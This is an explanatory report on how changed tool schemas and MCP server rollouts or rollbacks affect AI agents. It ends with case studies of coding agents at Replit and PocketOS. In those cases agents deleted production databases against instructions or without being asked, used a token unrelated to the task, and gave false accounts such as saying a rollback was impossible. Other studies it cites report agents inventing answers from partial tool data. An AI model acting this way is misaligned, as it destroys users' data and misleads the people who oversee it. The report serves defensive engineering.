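The three best models scored almost the same on the original servers, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell much less than the other two models' scores when the tools changed. A bank that compared them only on a fixed set of tools would not have seen this difference. Each score is an average of five evaluations. If those evaluations were independent, their variation suggests that GPT-5.4's drop is about five standard errors and clearly real, while Opus 4.6's is less than two and could be chance.

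Liu and colleagues suggest that tool changes hardly affect weak models because those models fail at the tasks anyway. This explanation fits Llama and the smaller Qwen model, but not Gemma, whose score started close to GPT-4o's and did not drop.

Among the three best models, errors in planning and in interpreting tool results each rose by about 35%. Malformed calls and wrong choices of tool did not rise significantly. Checking that an agent's calls match the new schema would therefore miss most of the added errors.

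Adding a tool had the worst estimated effect on a task's score (−0.96), followed by adding one while also rewording related descriptions (−0.90), and rewording a tool's description (−0.81). Removing redundant tools (−0.13) or parameters (+0.08) had little estimated effect. These estimates are rough. A task used almost four servers on average, so up to 19 changes could affect one score, and the team divided the effect equally among the changes involved. A harmless change could therefore be assigned part of a harmful one's effect.

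The team also gave GPT-5.4 extra components and tested it on the servers after five rounds. It scored 6.52 with a planning step, 6.60 with reflection on its own mistakes, and 6.71 with a memory of earlier workflows, which recovered nearly half of the lost 0.99 points. But the team reports no scores for these components on the original servers, so they may improve the agent's performance in general rather than help it adapt to changed tools. Memory can also preserve outdated knowledge. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes another benchmark, ProEvolve, in which records from earlier tool versions reduced the number of calls but did not raise success, and lowered it in several settings. The agents apparently relied on old beliefs about which tools existed instead of checking the current list.

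### Artificial changes, real versions and newer models

A language model's edits may differ from developers' edits. Liu and colleagues found that the two were about as similar to each other as successive real updates were, but similar code needn't have similar effects on an agent. They also excluded servers that require an access key. Companies often run these servers and update them more frequently, and a bank would be likely to use servers of this kind.

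In a smaller test with real versions of 50 servers, scores were lower on historical versions than on current ones, by 12.3% for GPT-5.4, 11.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.1% for Opus 4.6. However, the team had selected tasks that were solvable with the current servers, and an older version might lack a tool that a task needs. The main experiment has a milder form of the same problem, because its tasks suit the original tools and agents get no credit for using anything new that an update makes possible.

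DeepSeek-Chat wrote the tasks, tested the edited tools and graded the runs, so a single weakness in the model could affect all three steps. Human experts also ranked each task's three runs, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.73 to 0.85 with DeepSeek-Chat's. This agreement supports the average results more than the individual examples. In one example, Sonnet 4.6 had to publish a web page of the five latest papers on a subject. After a change to the description of the page-fetching tool, the agent added invalid options to a web address, got an error, and published papers from 2023 instead. The new description doesn't mention such options, so the agent might have made the same mistake with the old one. Only repeated runs with both descriptions could show whether the change was responsible.

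The commercial models in the study all have successors. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these successors, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 professional tasks and 25 tasks in ordinary software. The tests disturbed the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool schemas by removing information, adding irrelevant material or introducing errors. GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell by 5.7% on the professional tasks and 12.6% on the others, and Opus 5's fell by 15.8% and 11.6%. All ten models did worse on both sets, so disturbances still affect newer models. But these averages cover all twelve kinds of disturbance and do not isolate the effect of changed tools.

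The only breakdown by type of tool edit covers one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Its success rate fell by 21.1 points when a tool description was false, 5.3 when a tool was missing and 4.3 when an invented tool was added. These drops are net losses of only four tasks out of 19, one out of 19 and one out of 23. The small effect of extra tools differs from the result in *MCPEvol-Bench*, perhaps because the invented tools were irrelevant to the task, while those added in *MCPEvol-Bench* often overlapped with tools the agent needed.

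### When a changed tool returns a plausible answer

Suppose the bank's address lookup starts returning a customer's billing address instead of the delivery address. The call succeeds, the result looks normal and the card goes to the wrong place. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how often agents notice such faults by inserting them into 24 multi-step tasks. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so part of the 58.8% is probably false alarms. Telling one pair of models to check every result did not help. The models were fairly small or old, and stronger ones may do better.

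Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed version of a task after succeeding on the original. In 27, the model never expressed doubt, and in 13 its first error was to accept a wrong value and use it in later steps. They chose only failed runs, so the sample can't show how often doubt leads a model to recover.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents given partial data invented an answer in up to 38% of cases, but usually admitted failure when the tool refused the request outright. A bank may therefore be safer with a tool that returns an error than with one that returns an incomplete record.

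Graders can also miss these faults. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, secretly replaced the servers behind 16 benchmark tasks with copies that returned some wrong values. The agent received wrong values in 15 tasks, but the benchmark scored all 16 as successes. The same model served as agent and grader, which may have made the grader too lenient. The team found the errors without judging the agent's final reply, by repeating every call on the genuine server and comparing the two servers' answers.

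Ordinary test cases can miss a silent change too. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that need repair after an update to Python, Node.js or the database SQLite. For instance, one newer version of Python adds decimal numbers more accurately, so new totals no longer match those already stored in a ledger. A check on typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs from a fixed menu. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the release note to expose the change, cut this to 6.5%. Three inputs written by an inexpensive model that saw the release note and the stated requirements did almost as well, at 7.0%.

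The method worked less well on whole programs written by GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model in that study. Few of its programs were wrong, but the unusual input only reduced the share of wrong programs that got through from 71.3% to 48.1%. The study concerns code rather than agents' tool calls, but a bank can use the same idea. If a release note mentions a change for customers with two addresses, the bank should test with such a customer, because its usual test customers probably have one address.

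### Recording, retesting and checking the live tools

Every test result should include the full tool schemas that the harness put in the context, each server's version, and the versions of the software it depends on. The server's current tool list isn't enough, because the harness may have used an older stored copy. If the lost-card pass rate falls from 90% to 80%, engineers can compare hashes of the schemas to check quickly whether both sets of runs used the same ones.

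A new hash should trigger new tests. These tests have to include tasks that don't use the changed tool, because all the schemas normally share the agent's context and a new loan tool might distract the agent during a lost-card request. Engineers can run the same tasks with the old and new schemas side by side. If the server still accepts the old calls, the harness can keep showing customers' agents the old descriptions until the tests finish. Calls that span two versions need separate protection.

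Bharti recommends a similar trigger for people who audit registry descriptions, along with a periodic check of every entry. Watching only the servers with past changes works badly, since rechecking the 5% with the most changes caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

Hashes can't reveal a tool that behaves differently behind the same schema. For that, the bank needs scheduled calls to the live tools with known answers, such as an hourly lookup of a test customer's address. These calls don't involve the agent, so they are cheap and need no model as a grader. If a change affects a share $\phi$ of possible inputs, then $m$ randomly chosen inputs expose it with probability

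$$1-(1-\phi)^m$$

For a change that affects 5% of inputs, 8 inputs give a 34% chance of detection and 45 give a 90% chance.

The inputs also have to exercise the tool behavior being checked. In *ProbeID*, one altered mathematics tool escaped detection because the automatic test calls all requested data that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error. Tests of tools that order cards or move money need a test account or a sandbox. A smaller set of full agent runs should follow on a slower schedule, since correct tool results don't guarantee that the agent uses them correctly.

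### Pinning a version without missing security fixes

A bank that runs an MCP server itself can pin it, which means keeping it on a chosen version until engineers approve another. This prevents surprise changes to the schemas and gives the bank time to test. The bank usually can't pin a remote server that another company runs.

A tool's answers can change even when its server's version is pinned. Chen and colleagues also sent the same calls to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks, keeping every server's version fixed. The answers from seven tools changed. Three of these tools reported the weather, so their answers were supposed to change, and a fourth relied on an outside documentation service. The other three changed after a routine reinstallation, because their servers accepted a range of versions of a supporting library and the reinstallation brought in a different one. This altered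 only error messages, but a different library version could also cause more serious changes. Engineers should therefore pin the supporting libraries too and keep copies of everything, so that they can reinstall the version they tested. Without copies, old versions may stop working. Liu and colleagues downloaded 1,461 packages, and only 515 remained after they removed the servers they could not deploy.

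The main drawback is that a pinned server keeps its security holes. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 registered servers and found signs of a serious weakness in 11.1%, or about 7.6% after allowing for false alarms. Updating is also risky, because a new version may be malicious or come from a less trustworthy new owner. Servers that had silently changed what they advertised had about three times the odds of a serious finding. This is only an association, but it is a reason not to install every update automatically.

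Pins also tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) cites research that found most programs using popular Java interfaces stayed on one version. A pin therefore needs an expiry date and someone responsible for following security notices.

An urgent security fix can't wait for the full set of tests used for routine updates. The bank could instead check the critical actions, run a short regression test and start a canary the same day. About 29 runs would usually reveal a fall from 90% to 70%. They would often miss a fall to 85%, but missing one that small is usually less risky than leaving a known vulnerability in a system that can reach customers' accounts. If the short test fails, the bank can switch off the affected tool and send those requests to staff until it has a version that is secure and usable.

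## Tool calls that change meaning during a rollout or rollback

In a staged release, the old and new versions of a program run side by side. With tool servers, the overlap itself can cause harm, because an agent may read the new version's description and then send its call to a server still running the old one. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) reproduced this failure with published versions of real tool servers.

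### A safer default

GitHub's MCP server has a tool for creating repositories, with an optional field called "private". The tool used to create a public repository when an agent left this field out. SamMorrowDrums (2026), in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*, pointed out that agents could accidentally expose source code this way, and changed the default to private. The change appeared in version 1.4, which GitHub (2026) published on 17 June. The field's description had been "Whether repo should be private". The new one adds that the field "defaults to true (private) when omitted".

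Now suppose a company runs several copies of this server and is halfway through replacing version 1.3 with version 1.4:

1. The harness requests the list of tools, and the load balancer happens to pick a server with version 1.4.
2. The user wants a private repository called project-x. The model has read that private is the default, so it writes a call that contains only the name.
3. The load balancer sends this call to a server with version 1.3.
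4. Version 1.3 accepts the call and creates a public repository.

The model followed its instructions, the call fits both schemas, and no server returns an error. The call contains the tool's name and arguments but not which description the model read. MCP requests carry a version number, but it is the protocol's version, not the tool's.

Before the July 2026 revision of MCP dropped sessions, a server could issue an identifier that tied a client's later requests to the same server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A company that wants a client's request for the tool list and its later tool call to reach the same server version now has to arrange that itself.

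### How often a call reaches the wrong version

If a share $c$ of the servers is new and the load balancer picks a server independently at random for each request, the probability that an agent reads the new description and then reaches an old server is

$$c(1-c)$$

| New servers | All calls that combine the new description with an old server | Share of calls based on the new description that reach an old server |
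|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 95% |
| 25% | 18.75% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Only calls that omit the field cause harm. The opposite mismatch, an old description with a new server, is just as common but less dangerous here, because at worst it creates a private repository when someone wanted a public one.

The last column shows why a small canary gives little protection. When 5% of servers are new, few agents read the new description, but nearly all of those agents then send their calls to an old server. A slow rollout makes the problem worse because it prolongs the overlap between old and new servers, as do the soak periods that help engineers find slow faults. If the company raises the share of new servers steadily from 0 to 100%, the average mismatch rate is one in six, so a rollout over six days produces six times as many mismatched calls as a rollout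 over one day.

The canary comparison can even make the worse version look better. Suppose every user wants a private repository, and agents that read the old description always set the field explicitly. At a 5% canary, the new servers create no public repositories. The old servers create them in 5% of their calls, all from agents that read the new description. An engineer who compares the two groups of servers will conclude that the new version is better and widen the rollout. Grouping the same calls by the description the agent read shows that 95% of calls based on the new description create public repositories, while none of the others do. Engineers therefore need to record both the version that supplied the description and the version that ran the call.

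If all the company's agents share one stored tool list, there is a 5% chance that it came from a new server. In that case, 95% of the calls that omit the field go wrong until the list expires. The average is still 4.75% of such calls, but the company may see no failures on most days and hundreds on one.

### Why rollback can be worse

After a full rollback, only old servers remain, so they will receive every call that an agent wrote from the new tool description and that has not yet run. Such calls may be waiting for a person's approval or for a retry after a lost connection.

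Suppose a new version of the bank's card-ordering tool posts cards inactive by default, while the old version posted them active. The agent writes 600 orders an hour, and each waits an average of ten minutes for staff approval, so about 100 orders are waiting at any moment. If the bank rolls back after a complete rollout and the agent has relied on the new default, about 100 active cards go into the post. If it rolls back from a 5% canary, about five do. The staff who approved these orders had good reason to think the cards would be inactive.

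A similar mismatch caused a well-known loss at the broker Knight Capital in 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight installed new trading code in stages that July. The code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August, the flag activated the new code on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth, which sent out orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

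While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers still had the old function, so after the rollback the reused flag started Power Peg on them too, which made the problem worse. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

### What Kim and Kang tested

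Kim and Kang ran the unmodified GitHub servers and recorded the requests that would have gone to GitHub, so the tests created no real repositories. In one test, they put two old and two new servers behind a load balancer that ignored the content of calls. Whenever a call based on the new description omitted the field and reached an old server, that server requested a public repository. When the call set the field to true, both versions requested a private one.

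They also tested a rollback on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines. A gateway had stored version 1.4's description, and a model used it to write a call that gave only the repository's name. While the call was waiting, Kubernetes replaced all four servers with version 1.3 using its default update procedure. Every call that waited through the rollback resulted in a request for a public repository, while the control calls, whose servers stayed the same, resulted in requests for private ones. The network address never changed, so the gateway had no sign that a different version was answering.

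Notifying the client of the change doesn't necessarily help. In another test, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a call in OpenAI's Codex, and the tool's default changed while Codex waited for permission to run the call. The server announced that its tool list had changed, but Codex kept the call unchanged. All 12 calls had the new effect instead of the effect they would have had when the model wrote them. The test used an invented tool, so it shows that the failure can happen in a commercial agent but doesn't measure how often it does.

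Microsoft's tool server for its Azure cloud had a problem like GitHub's. When an agent creates a database service without specifying network access, version beta.31 allows access from the public internet and beta.32 blocks it. Kim and Kang sent calls for 30 resource names to both versions and saw this difference every time.

These tests show that the mismatch reverses the result whenever it occurs, but not how many companies have suffered from it. The percentages above depend on random routing, and the actual number of harmful calls depends on how often models rely on defaults.

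### Changes behind an unchanged description

Comparing the old and new schemas would reveal the GitHub and Azure changes, but not a change in the code alone.

DBHub, a server that lets agents query databases, has a read-only mode. In version 0.22.2, a certain command could change the database even in this mode. Version 0.22.6 refuses the command. Kim and Kang got these results in five runs out of five. The relevant description is the same in both versions. If a bank rolls back from 0.22.6 to fix an unrelated problem, it loses the protection, but the schema's hash stays the same.

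A tool call's result can also change when the program and schema stay the same. Kim and Kang had a small model write a request to list all tasks in OpenClaw, an agent program, during a session that had no tasks. After a reconnection, the request reached another session and returned that session's task, although the description and arguments were identical. A harness therefore has to record the code version, configuration and session as well as the schema to determine what a call will do.

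Current software often doesn't act even on visible changes. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined what happens when a tool the user has approved starts to accept a wider range of inputs. The official Python and TypeScript SDKs for MCP sent the wider call without comparing the schemas. In VS Code, approvals carried over because they depend on the tool's name.

Asking for approval after every change would be tiresome. Across the updates in the study, that rule led to 2,004 new approvals for existing tools, 807 of them for changes only to descriptions or titles. A company could skip those 807, but it might then miss a changed default, because a description may be the only place where a tool's developer states one.

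### Explicit arguments and sticky routing

The easiest protection is to set every field that matters explicitly. A call that sets "private" to true gives the same result on both GitHub versions. The harness can do this without relying on the model, by filling in omitted fields with the defaults from the schema that the model read.

Setting a field explicitly fails when the old version lacks that field. Azure's beta.31 has no setting for public access and always allows it, so an instruction to block access has no effect there. Explicit fields also don't help with DBHub, where the versions differ in how the server checks the command. Nor do they prevent a call from reaching a different version from the one whose schema the model read. This happened in nine of the 16 completed calls when Kim and Kang used a prompt to make the model write safe values, and any other difference between the versions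 could still have affected those calls.

Sticky routing prevents the mismatch by sending a client's tool-list request and its later calls to the same version. It eliminated the problem in the test with four servers. During Anthropic's server faults in 2025, by contrast, sticky routing concentrated the harm on a few users.

Sticky routing has to follow the version, not just the network connection, because some software that links agents to MCP servers opens a new session between reading the tool list and making the call. It also can't protect a waiting call during a rollback, since the server that the call should return to is gone.

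A team that controls all the servers can avoid the overlap by releasing the code and the description separately. It first installs the new code everywhere with the old description, then publishes the new description once no old code remains. To roll back, it withdraws the new description, waits for stored lists to expire and pending calls to finish, and then restores the old code. Kim and Kang did not test this order, but in the GitHub example it would prevent agents that relied on the new default from reaching the old code. This order works only if the new code is safe for agents that have read the old description.

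Another simple option is to give a changed tool a new name. An old server would return an error for the unknown name, which is far better than creating a public repository. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends keeping old schemas available for a while after such a change so that other companies have time to adapt.

### Letting old calls finish, or refusing them

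A company can also keep the outgoing version running for calls that agents have already written, while new conversations use the incoming version. Engineers call this draining. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a similar practice for the agents themselves, called a rainbow deployment. Because an agent may be partway through a long task when an update arrives, Anthropic runs both versions at once and shifts traffic gradually.

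Draining preserves the meaning of every call, but it can take days if approvals are slow. A timeout prolongs it further, because engineers must find out whether the action took place before retiring the server. Draining is also a poor choice if the bank is rolling back a dangerous new version, because it keeps that version in service.

With exact pinning, each call may run only on the version whose description the model read. If that version is no longer available, the call fails, and the agent has to write a new one from the current description. A person may also have to approve the new call. Pinning is safe, but it blocks many calls that would have given the same result on either version.

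Kim and Kang's own solution is to check each waiting call separately. An engineer first writes a profile of the tool, listing where in the source code to look and which effects matter. A program uses this profile to derive a rule for each version. For GitHub's tool, the rules are that an omitted field means private in 1.4 and public in 1.3. When the agent writes a call, the harness records the most that the call may do, for example create project-x with private access. It also applies the rule for one named fallback version to the call's arguments. The call may later run on the fallback only if that result stays within the recorded limits, and only after the original version has finished all its work.

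A comparison of four policies used six calls that an agent had written for version 1.4. Three calls set a field to true and three omitted it. Version 1.4 then went out of service, leaving only 1.3.

| Policy | Calls with "private" set to true | Calls without the field | Calls that need a new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning | None run | None run | 6 |
| Refuse version 1.3 for all calls | None run | None run | 6 |
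| Allow version 1.3 for all calls | All 3 run safely | All 3 turn public | 0 |
| Check each call | All 3 run safely | None run | 3 |

The check worked as designed, but the test used only two different calls, each repeated three times, and Kim and Kang chose them to show the difference. The practical benefit depends on how many waiting calls state every important field. If 95 of the bank's 100 waiting orders do, the check avoids 95 new approvals. If only five do, pinning is almost as good and much simpler.

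### The cost of checking each call

The main drawback is the need for profiles. Each covers one operation of one tool, with a limited set of arguments, and requires the tool's source code, which a bank usually can't get for another company's remote server. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles and applied them to 32 official releases, and the profiles worked unchanged on 29. The other three were DBHub releases in which the developers had moved the relevant code, so a person would have had to review them. Kim and Kang chose the releases around known changes in behaviour, and the result doesn't show how much upkeep profiles for other tools would need.

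The check also depends on the profile's accuracy. If the profile's author overlooks a configuration setting that affects privacy, the program can approve a harmful call. A second program regenerates every rule from the source code, which catches processing mistakes but not effects missing from the profile.

Kim and Kang also require that the harness name the fallback version when the agent writes the call. In one test, calls whose record included a certificate for version 1.5 ran on that version in all three trials. When engineers issued the same certificate after the agent had written the call, the call did not run on that version in any trial. They reason that a person's approval covers only the versions allowed at that time, but accept that a company could instead approve any future version whose effects stay within the limits. A bank that keeps the stricter rule should list the previous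 version as the fallback for every call, since an emergency rollback will usually return to that version.

The delay is small compared with the seconds a model often takes to respond. On a single machine, the two main checks together typically added less than half a millisecond. Across three cloud machines, a call took about 10 milliseconds longer, and with 32 simultaneous calls, throughput fell to 63% of normal. If the shared version register fails, no calls run, which may be acceptable for ordering bank cards but not for every balance lookup.

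### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback doesn't reverse calls that have already run, even if it handles every waiting call correctly. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which engineers can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which they can only partly restore. The company can make a public repository private again in seconds, but anyone who copied the code still has it. Similarly, the company can't take back an email promising a refund once the customer has read it.

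Some actions can be undone. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes that developers pair each action with a step that undoes it. The harness keeps a log and, after a failure, runs the undo steps in reverse order. If the bank's agent changed an address and then ordered a card, the harness must cancel the card before restoring the address, or the cancellation notice may go to the wrong address.

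An undo step can fail too, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns, and whether it works depends on what the outside company allows. The card manufacturer may accept cancellations for only an hour. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), MCP's existing flags don't show the harness which action reverses a call, who may carry it out, what it costs or how long it remains possible. The bank has to find this out for each tool and record it before the release.

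Restoring an agent from a saved checkpoint can add new errors. If the checkpoint was saved just before the agent ordered a card, the restored agent may order a second one. To prevent this, the harness needs a separate record of completed outside actions that survives the restoration. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments was rarer than the ability to undo changes inside the agent. Undoing outside effects also requires preparation, because engineers can trace the consequences of a bad record only if the harness noted which actions relied on it.

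An agent's memory can preserve the original mismatch after every server has returned to the old version. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process, called dreaming, that looks for patterns in past sessions and updates the agents' stored memory, either automatically or after a person's review. Suppose such a process stored the note "cards are inactive by default, so leave the setting out" while the bank's new card tool was live. After the rollback, the agent reads the old tool's description correctly but may still follow the note. It would then create active cards in new conversations for weeks, long after the stored tool lists had expired.

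*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) raises the same problem within a single task, where facts in an agent's context can become false once engineers restore its environment. Deleting everything the agent learned since the release would remove the bad note, but also a customer's new address or a request not to be phoned. The bank can avoid losing such customer information by storing it separately from notes about tools, and by labelling each note with the tool version it describes. After a rollback, the harness can leave out notes about the withdrawn version.

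## Coding agents that deleted production databases

A staging environment protects customers only if an agent working there can't reach production. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted two companies' live databases against their users' instructions. Both agents had access to credentials that worked on live data, so the instructions were the only safeguard.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build and host programs by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He then declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. During the freeze, some of the agent's queries returned no results, and it ran commands that deleted the database,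 which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Replit gave each app one database, which served both the version under development and the live one, so the agent could reach the live data without finding a password or getting around a restriction. SaaStr had not realised this and accepts some of the blame for it.

The agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and Gil, in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, also credits him with the recovery. A Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit instead. Both versions may be partly right if Lemkin used Replit's restore function, but this can't be determined from the accounts.

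The agent's false answer is at least as likely to have come from ignorance as from dishonesty, though Lemkin and much of the press called it a lie. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on the subject. Either way, a user in an emergency should check recovery options with the hosting company instead of relying on the agent.

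### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the loss a day later. Railway's side comes from its employee Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two agree on the destructive call, while the details of the task come from Crane alone:

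1. On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it met a login that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It found a Railway token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
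4. It used the token to send Railway's API a single request to delete a volume, which turned out to be the production one.
5. The API carried out the deletion immediately, and the volume's backups disappeared from the customer's view.

Neither account establishes why the agent chose that volume. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, but a model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation in its context, and the explanation may only be a likely reply to an angry question. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked".

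PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the deleted data on Sunday, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

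Crane wrote before the recovery, and Railway later disputed or qualified several of his points:

| Subject | Crane, 25 April | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every Railway token has full powers | This one had access to the whole account, but narrower types existed |
| Backups | Deleted along with the volume | Attached backups only looked unavailable; Railway also kept copies offsite |
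| Response | No answer about recovery after more than 30 hours | Data restored within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane |

Railway is right about the token types, since its *Public API* lists a project token that works in only one environment. But PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains, and Railway lists no such type. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a token limited to production could apparently have deleted the production volume.

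Crane had good reason to fear that the backups were lost, because Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The two claims about response time are compatible, since Railway counts from when its chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch with Crane. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane later said Cooper "stepped in fast".

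Other customers could not count on a similar recovery. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* deleting the wrong production volume with the same API command. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, while deletions made in the dashboard could be reversed within 48 hours. The thread does not mention any recovery of the data.

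### Why more test runs would have been weak protection

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a destructive act in each session. The chance that 1,000 test sessions are all clean is

$$(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 90\%$$

but 100,000 live sessions would bring about ten such acts. With 1,000 clean sessions, the team can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to 300 acts in 100,000 sessions. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one act at the 1 in 10,000 rate, the team needs about 30,000 sessions. At the $5 to $15 that Bhardwaj gives for a complex agent run, these cost $150,000 to $450,000, and the team would have to repeat them whenever the model, prompt or tools changed.

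A canary release isn't much help either. If it takes 5% of the 100,000 live sessions, it has a 39% chance of including at least one destructive act, and by the time the act is detected, a customer may already have lost a database.

The rate in testing may also be much lower than in live use, because a loss like PocketOS's requires several conditions at once. If one session in 100 hits a login error, one machine in ten has a powerful token, and the agent misuses the token in one in ten sessions with both, the combined rate is the 1 in 10,000. On a clean test machine without the token, or with mock tools like Nubank's, the agent can't cause the loss however many times the team runs it.

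Engineers can make the failure easier to detect by creating the dangerous conditions on purpose. They can break the login in every test session and leave a decoy token that records any attempt to use it but deletes nothing. The failure rate is then one in ten, so 22 sessions have a 90% chance of revealing the failure. This method works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and a model that recognises the decoy as a test may behave better than it would in real use.

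Testing one agent also provides little evidence of how another will behave. According to Crane, Cooper's first reaction to the deletion included "We have evals for this". Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own agent, but the agent at PocketOS was Cursor, and it called Railway's API directly.

A company also cannot rely on a better model to prevent such deletions. Crane stresses that PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model at the time. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that this model's successor, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, only part of which could be recovered from backups.

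### Separate databases and credentials

An instruction can make a destructive call less likely, but a call without the necessary permission fails whatever the model writes. The expected number of permanent losses is

$$\text{sessions}\times P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{reaches live data}\mid\text{attempt})\times P(\text{no recovery}\mid\text{live data deleted})$$

Better models, prompts and tests make an agent less likely to attempt a deletion. Permissions make an attempt less likely to reach live data, and delayed deletion and backups make the loss less likely to be permanent. If 100,000 sessions produce ten attempts, one attempt in 20 reaches live data, and one in ten of those deletions can't be recovered, the expected number of permanent losses is 0.05. It would be ten if every attempt reached live data and none could be recovered. A team can check most permissions with a few direct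 calls, because the same forbidden call should fail every time.

Replit changed the second probability by giving apps separate development and production databases, at first in beta, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports. A program finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL. According to Replit's documentation, this setting has one value in the agent's sessions and another in the published app. The same code therefore works in both places, but the agent's sessions connect to the development data.

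Replit does not let the agent modify the production database, but the agent can still affect it indirectly. When a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to production. If the agent deletes a column in development and the user publishes without noticing, the live data in that column could disappear too. Someone has to review structural changes, particularly deletions, before publishing.

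Separation also makes development less convenient, because test data differs from live data and the difference grows over time. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds them "a little annoying" during rapid development. Others suggest connecting the live app to the development database, or asking the agent for a script that copies development data into production. The first suggestion would restore the setup that led to the loss of Lemkin's database.

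Separate databases would not have been enough at PocketOS, where the agent was working in staging. A coding agent on a developer's machine can usually read the same files as the developer, including any passwords and tokens in them. A bank should run such an agent in an isolated container that holds only the project's files and a login for staging. If the agent needs to look at production, it should get a separate, read-only login.

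Not every host offers a read-only token. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* (dimau), a user asks for one some months after the PocketOS incident. The accepted answer is that Railway has none, and it recommends instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. Cursor's instructions at PocketOS already included a rule against destructive git commands unless the user asked for them, and Crane says the project also had its own safety rules.

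Railway also promotes an MCP server that gives agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived access to the projects a user selects. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and an old token left on the machine still gives access to the API, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection in writing that an agent therefore can't "go rogue".

### Confirmation, delayed deletion and backups

Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message or an email. Asking the caller to type "DELETE" would not be enough, because an agent can type it too.

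Railway's own agent already works in a similar way. It stages destructive changes, which take effect only after the user reviews and deploys them. In May 2026, danniel-porto reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026) that this agent had replaced a volume and erased all its data. An automated reply pointed out that the screenshots marked both changes as "Discarded", so they had never taken effect. Apparently, the agent had proposed a disastrous change and described it as done, and the staging step had protected the data.

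Asking for confirmation interrupts people, and it would break scripts that create and delete temporary databases all day. People who approve many harmless requests may also stop reading them. Railway instead chose to delay permanent deletion through its API, announcing in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that deleted volumes would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as they already did when deleted from the dashboard. Scripts keep working, and a customer who notices a mistake within that time can reverse it.

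The delay can also confuse users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw a deleted volume still on the list, concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so the API's reply should state that the deletion is scheduled and when it will take effect. The delay also may not protect against every kind of data loss, since a reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) suggests that it applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping one.

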